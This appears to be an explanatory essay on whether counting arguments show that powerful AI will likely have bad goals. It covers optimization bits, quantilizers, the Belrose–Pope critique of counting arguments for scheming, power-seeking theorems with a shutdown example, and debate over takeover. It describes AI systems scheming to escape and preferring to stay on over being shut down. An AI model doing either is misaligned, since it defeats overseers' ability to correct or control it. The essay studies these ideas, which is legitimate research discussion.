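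| Distribution | Chance of a good outcome | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random arrangements of the Earth's atoms | Vanishingly small | An enormous number |
| The coming year, given the world as it is | 99%, for example | 0.01 |
| After somebody builds a powerful AI, according to an optimist | 90%, for example | 0.15 |
| After somebody builds a powerful AI, according to a pessimist | 1%, for example | 6.6 |

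Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe would find a good outcome about as surprising as six or seven heads in a row from flips of a fair coin. The enormous figure for atoms is neither necessary for this view nor evidence for it, since the figure would be just as large if powerful AI were perfectly safe. The last two rows also don't measure optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense, because they describe a world that already contains a powerful optimizer.

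### How good is good enough

The threshold for a good outcome can matter as much as the baseline. Suppose a perfect future would meet 100 independent requirements, each with a baseline probability of 1/2. The size of the good region then depends on how many requirements people insist on.

| Requirements a future must meet | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 100 |
| At least 90 | 56 |
| At least 75 | 22 |
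| At least 60 | 5.1 |
| At least 50 | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is a reason to set the threshold near the top of this table, at least for the values whose absence would be fatal. Accepting any 75 of the 100 makes the target more than 10<sup>23</sup> times as large as requiring all of them.

The 100-bit figure also assumes that the requirements are independent. If they are always met or missed together, meeting all of them takes only 1 bit. The number of bits each requirement adds depends on how probable it is once the earlier ones are met. If the first has a probability of 1/2 and each of the others is then 99% likely, the total is 2.4 bits. Requirements can also conflict. If no future can offer both complete safety and complete freedom, a target that requires both is empty.

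In ordinary life, many requirements are met together because the same people look after them. A society whose members are alive and run their own affairs will usually have music, friendship and research without anyone specifying them. If an AI had to learn each value separately in training and then arranged everything itself, its errors about different values might be closer to independent. The case that good outcomes are a very small region is therefore stronger for an AI that decides everything than for one that leaves most decisions to people.

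An AI's own threshold for accepting a plan also matters. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, considers AIs that have only a *proxy* for what people value, meaning a score that usually, but not always, tracks it. The plan with the highest score is likely to be one that the proxy overrates. The aim of soft optimization is to do well on average without selecting for these overestimates.

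One way to do this is to use a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of some ordinary set of plans instead of taking the top one. If it picks from the best 1/1,024, it exerts at least 10 bits of optimization by the proxy's ordering, and no kind of plan becomes more than 1,024 times as likely as it was in the ordinary set. If one ordinary plan in a million would be catastrophic, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most about once in 1,000 times. A maximizer would choose a catastrophic plan every time if that plan had the highest score.

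The "value target" in Gillen's title is a region of goal space, not outcome space. A quantilizer's proxy has to be reliable across a broad class of good plans, but not for the few ranked highest, so more proxies are good enough. Quantilizing works only if catastrophes are rare among ordinary plans. It also gives up what the best plans would have achieved, which might tempt somebody else to run a maximizer.

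### A large target that an optimizer still misses

Defenders of the small-target view can reply that the exact size of the good region hardly matters, because an AI that optimizes a different ordering will push whatever it doesn't value to extremes, and almost any human ordering ranks those extremes low.

Suppose an AI divides 100 units of land between data centres and farms, and people need at least 20 units of farmland to survive. If all divisions are equally likely, 80% of them are acceptable, so hitting the good region takes only 0.32 bits of optimization. An AI that values only data centres will still miss it, because it will leave no farmland.

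This argument is better than the one from rarity because it doesn't need a baseline, but it does depend on the form of the AI's preferences. Let x be the land for data centres, y the farmland, and w the weight the AI gives to farmland. If the AI maximizes x + wy, it leaves no farmland whenever w is below 1, so a weight of 0.99 is no better than zero. If it maximizes log x + w log y, so that each extra unit of land matters less than the one before, it leaves 100w/(1 + w) of the 100 units as farmland. A weight of 0.25 is enough to provide the 20 units people need. Whether a little concern for humans would save them therefore depends on whether the AI's other goals have diminishing returns.

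The argument also requires that the AI's goal lead it to compete with people for resources they need. An AI that proves theorems on a fixed set of computers has no use for farmland, but one that can build more computers has a use for it.

Not every extreme is dangerous, either. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, discusses everyday proxies, such as test scores for education and GDP for welfare, and looks for the conditions under which maximizing a proxy does harm. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second program, trained on past cases, picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system searched through enough plans, they expect it would tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That would be terrible for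 patients, but they see no reason why the system would hack its own server or blackmail the management, because those plans lack the simple features that mark a plan as safe in the training data.

The extremes defence is therefore strongest for an AI that pursues a goal in the wider world without limit and can overcome resistance. The defence doesn't show that training will produce such an AI.

### Rabbits, schemers and sums

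Some people try to fill this gap by counting, inferring that an AI will probably have a bad goal because there are many more bad goals than good ones. Yudkowsky rejects the same inference in biology when he answers creationists, because natural selection doesn't make rabbits by shaking atoms in a box. We can't use the odds under random shuffling to predict what a selective process will produce.

Gyges gives the same answer to Yudkowsky in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Evolution would be wildly unlikely to make the protein that lets people see green from scratch, but the protein for red is about 96% similar, so evolution can easily get from one to the other. AI developers likewise start from human data and earlier systems instead of drawing minds at random. Gyges argues that Yudkowsky and Soares can sensibly call an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" only if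 they imagine a random draw.

A selective process can also reliably produce something its owner doesn't want, so that conclusion is too quick. Natural selection made rabbits because they were good at reproducing, not because a farmer wanted them. The answer to creationists, that selection can reliably produce rare things, removes the argument from rarity, but we still need to find out what training selects for.

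Belrose and Pope make the most detailed case against counting. They address *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims so that it can later escape and pursue its own. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had written that a wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. In that sense, he argued, there are "more" schemers, so we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal.

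Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A neural network that learns a general rule must behave in a specific way on new examples, while one that memorizes its training examples can do anything on new ones. So there are "more" networks that memorize, and training should produce one of those.

They apply this to a network that other researchers trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, so there are about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup> possible tables that give one answer for every pair. The training data contained 992 correct sums, and about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> tables match all of them. Networks trained this way do learn to add, even though the share of these matching tables that get even half the remaining sums right is too small for standard software to calculate.

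Choosing one table takes about 1.43 billion bits, and the 992 examples supply only about 14,000. The rest comes from the network's preference for some functions over others. Researchers have trained "poisoned" networks that classify their training images almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones, so this preference doesn't simply reflect an inability to represent bad functions.

Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility. They say the principle works for dice only because people make dice fair. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AIs is perhaps 0.1% or less.

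The parody shows that one kind of function can outnumber another without being more likely. The figure of 0.1% needs much more support, because a bias that favours correct addition might not favour honest goals. Belrose and Pope offer some further reasons. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. They left a fuller treatment of these biases to a later post.

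Belrose and Pope also question whether there are goals to count. They regard talk of goals as a way of summarizing behaviour, and give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Nothing in its evolution determines whether it "really" aims at flies or at small black dots, because the dots in its surroundings are usually flies. In their view, all that matters is that an AI behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet. But the two descriptions of the frog lead to different predictions if somebody moves it to a place where most dots aren't flies, and the worry about powerful AI is largely about such changes in surroundings.

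### What the defenders count

Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that a counting argument can count complete specifications of a program instead of functions. Simple rules then have more versions because they leave more bits free. Among 20-bit strings, a rule that fixes 5 bits leaves 15 free and so has 32,768 versions, while a rule that fixes 15 bits has only 32. Counted this way, a general rule for addition can easily have more versions than a list of memorized sums, so the argument no longer implies that networks will fail to generalize.

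Byrnes thought that goals would still come out badly. A program with its goal left blank is simpler than one whose goal is to be helpful, and the random bits that fill the blank will probably not specify helpfulness. If training instead produced the simplest possible goal, that goal would be wrong too.

He also argued that success at addition is weak evidence about an AI that can scheme. Such an AI would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so good results would fit every goal equally well. He accepted that the count provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out scheming.

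Another commenter asked what counting adds once simpler possibilities get more weight. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender answered that one multiplies each count by a probability, and that human values remain unlikely under every reasonable weighting he could think of.

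The first commenter asked why that reasoning didn't also rule out image classifiers and helpful chatbots. His example was a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training games, the problem went away, although countless strange goals would also have fitted those games. The example supports him for programs too simple to scheme, which is the limit of Byrnes's point.

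### A billion bits for a small language model

The distinction between functions and networks has some experimental support. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that each type of network, even with random weights, tends to compute functions of a certain complexity. A baseline that treats all weight settings as equally likely therefore differs from one that treats all behaviours as equally likely.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, try to calculate the first kind of baseline probability for real networks. They treat a trained network as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. They move from that point in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original's by more than a small amount, and record the distance. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the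 volume of the region in which the network behaves almost the same. They then estimate how likely a randomly initialized network is to fall in that region.

The simplest version of this method almost always greatly underestimates the volume. In a space with millions of dimensions, most of the volume lies along a few rare directions in which the weights can change a long way without much effect, and random sampling tends to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose partly correct for this by sampling the more promising directions more often, based on information that common training programs already record.

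Their main example is Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate the chance of drawing it at random as 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>, which is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per weight. They compare this with correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. They don't know how accurate the estimate is, and because the method tends to underestimate volume, the real number of bits may be a good deal lower.

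The relative sizes are more informative. The region shrank during training, and a poisoned image classifier had a smaller region than a normal one. The second result fits the idea that networks that generalize well are more common than those that don't, as Byrnes's version of counting requires.

Scherlis and Belrose's figure of 1.2 billion bits comes from measuring the neighbourhood of a single network. It is not the optimization power of training, which would require counting every network that predicts text at least as well. Their measurement leaves out, for example, a copy of the network with its internal units in a different order, which behaves identically but lies elsewhere in the space. Many of the bits may therefore come from singling out one network among many that would have done just as well. Still, developers routinely train working language models, which nobody would expect to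 find by drawing weights at random.

Scherlis and Belrose compare behaviour on 20 passages of text, so their measurement doesn't cover goals, and two networks that predict those passages equally well could act differently elsewhere. They suggest that future work might estimate how many starting points lead to a given behaviour *after* training, which would come very close to the probability that training produces it. The dispute is about the distribution of those probabilities across AI goals, but measuring it would also require a reliable way to tell what goal a network has.

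### What "most" goals would do

Other researchers have tried to prove that most kinds of goals lead to trouble. The philosopher David Thorstad examines several such proofs, including one from 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple example of the idea, an AI can either accept being shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other states also turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that doesn't.

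In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that people design reward functions rather than drawing them at random, so results about "most" reward functions show at best that designers need to use some judgement. Choosing a good reward function may be very hard, but he says this "must be argued for, not assumed". He adds that a reason to want power is not a reason to seize it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

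This is a sound objection to arguing from what is true of most reward functions. It doesn't address the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think an AI may develop goals other than those its designers rewarded. Thorstad himself notes that what a system learns to optimize internally can differ from the function used to train it.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the share of friendly goals depends on how one describes the possibilities, just as the score of a small square depends on whether one counts squares by side length or by area. A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share under almost any description that didn't build friendliness in. The author called this reply "a counting argument about counting arguments" because it treats all descriptions alike.

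The commenter then made the argument more concrete by considering every possible setting of an enormous neural network's weights. Some settings would give a superintelligence, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The author replied that of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. But evolution has produced legs again and again. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that just as reliably produces AIs that don't kill people.

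By the end, the two held similar views. The commenter's offhand estimates began with a chance of 1 in 10<sup>9,999</sup> that a random superintelligence is friendly. He raised this to about 20% for one built from a model trained on human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. In bits, the figure falls from about 33,000 to 2.3 and then to 1. By his figures, the initial count has almost no influence on the final answer. He still thought the count was informative, but agreed that nearly all the work is in finding out how training changes it.

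### Cookies, genes and second chances

In material accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that many different goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of these goals would have disastrous results if the AI pursued them hard enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that one could say the same of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Most possible motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, but nobody infers that the colleague is probably a poisoner.

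The example works because people have long experience of colleagues, and very few have turned out to be poisoners. People can therefore consider how common different motives are among real colleagues instead of listing every conceivable motive. Barnett and colleagues think millions of daily conversations with AIs provide similar experience. One commenter on the essay replied that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are far more capable, so experience with current systems may not be representative.

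Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every weight in a network directly, so they consider it more like human learning. They therefore expect a network to acquire the values it is trained to have, just as someone raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very likely come to condemn it too.

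Another commenter answered that developers control those weights only through a fairly simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, both of which would easily fit into a genome. Developers can change every weight without knowing which changes would produce a particular goal. The reply weakens the contrast, but it doesn't restore the analogy with evolution, because the training data also shapes what a network learns.

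Barnett and colleagues add that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitic rants, is human rather than alien. A reader thought this missed the point, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. If that is right, a goal can be close to ordinary human goals and still lead to outcomes outside the good region, at least when its owner has more power than everyone else combined.

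The two sides also disagree about how many attempts people will get. If each attempt to build a safe AI had an independent 1 in 8 chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 74% of the time, and learning from failures would improve the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a first failure with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer humanity. Developers could find and correct mistakes during that period. One commenter doubted that the warning would be so gradual, pointing out that early humans were more intelligent than other animals long before they suddenly came to dominate them.
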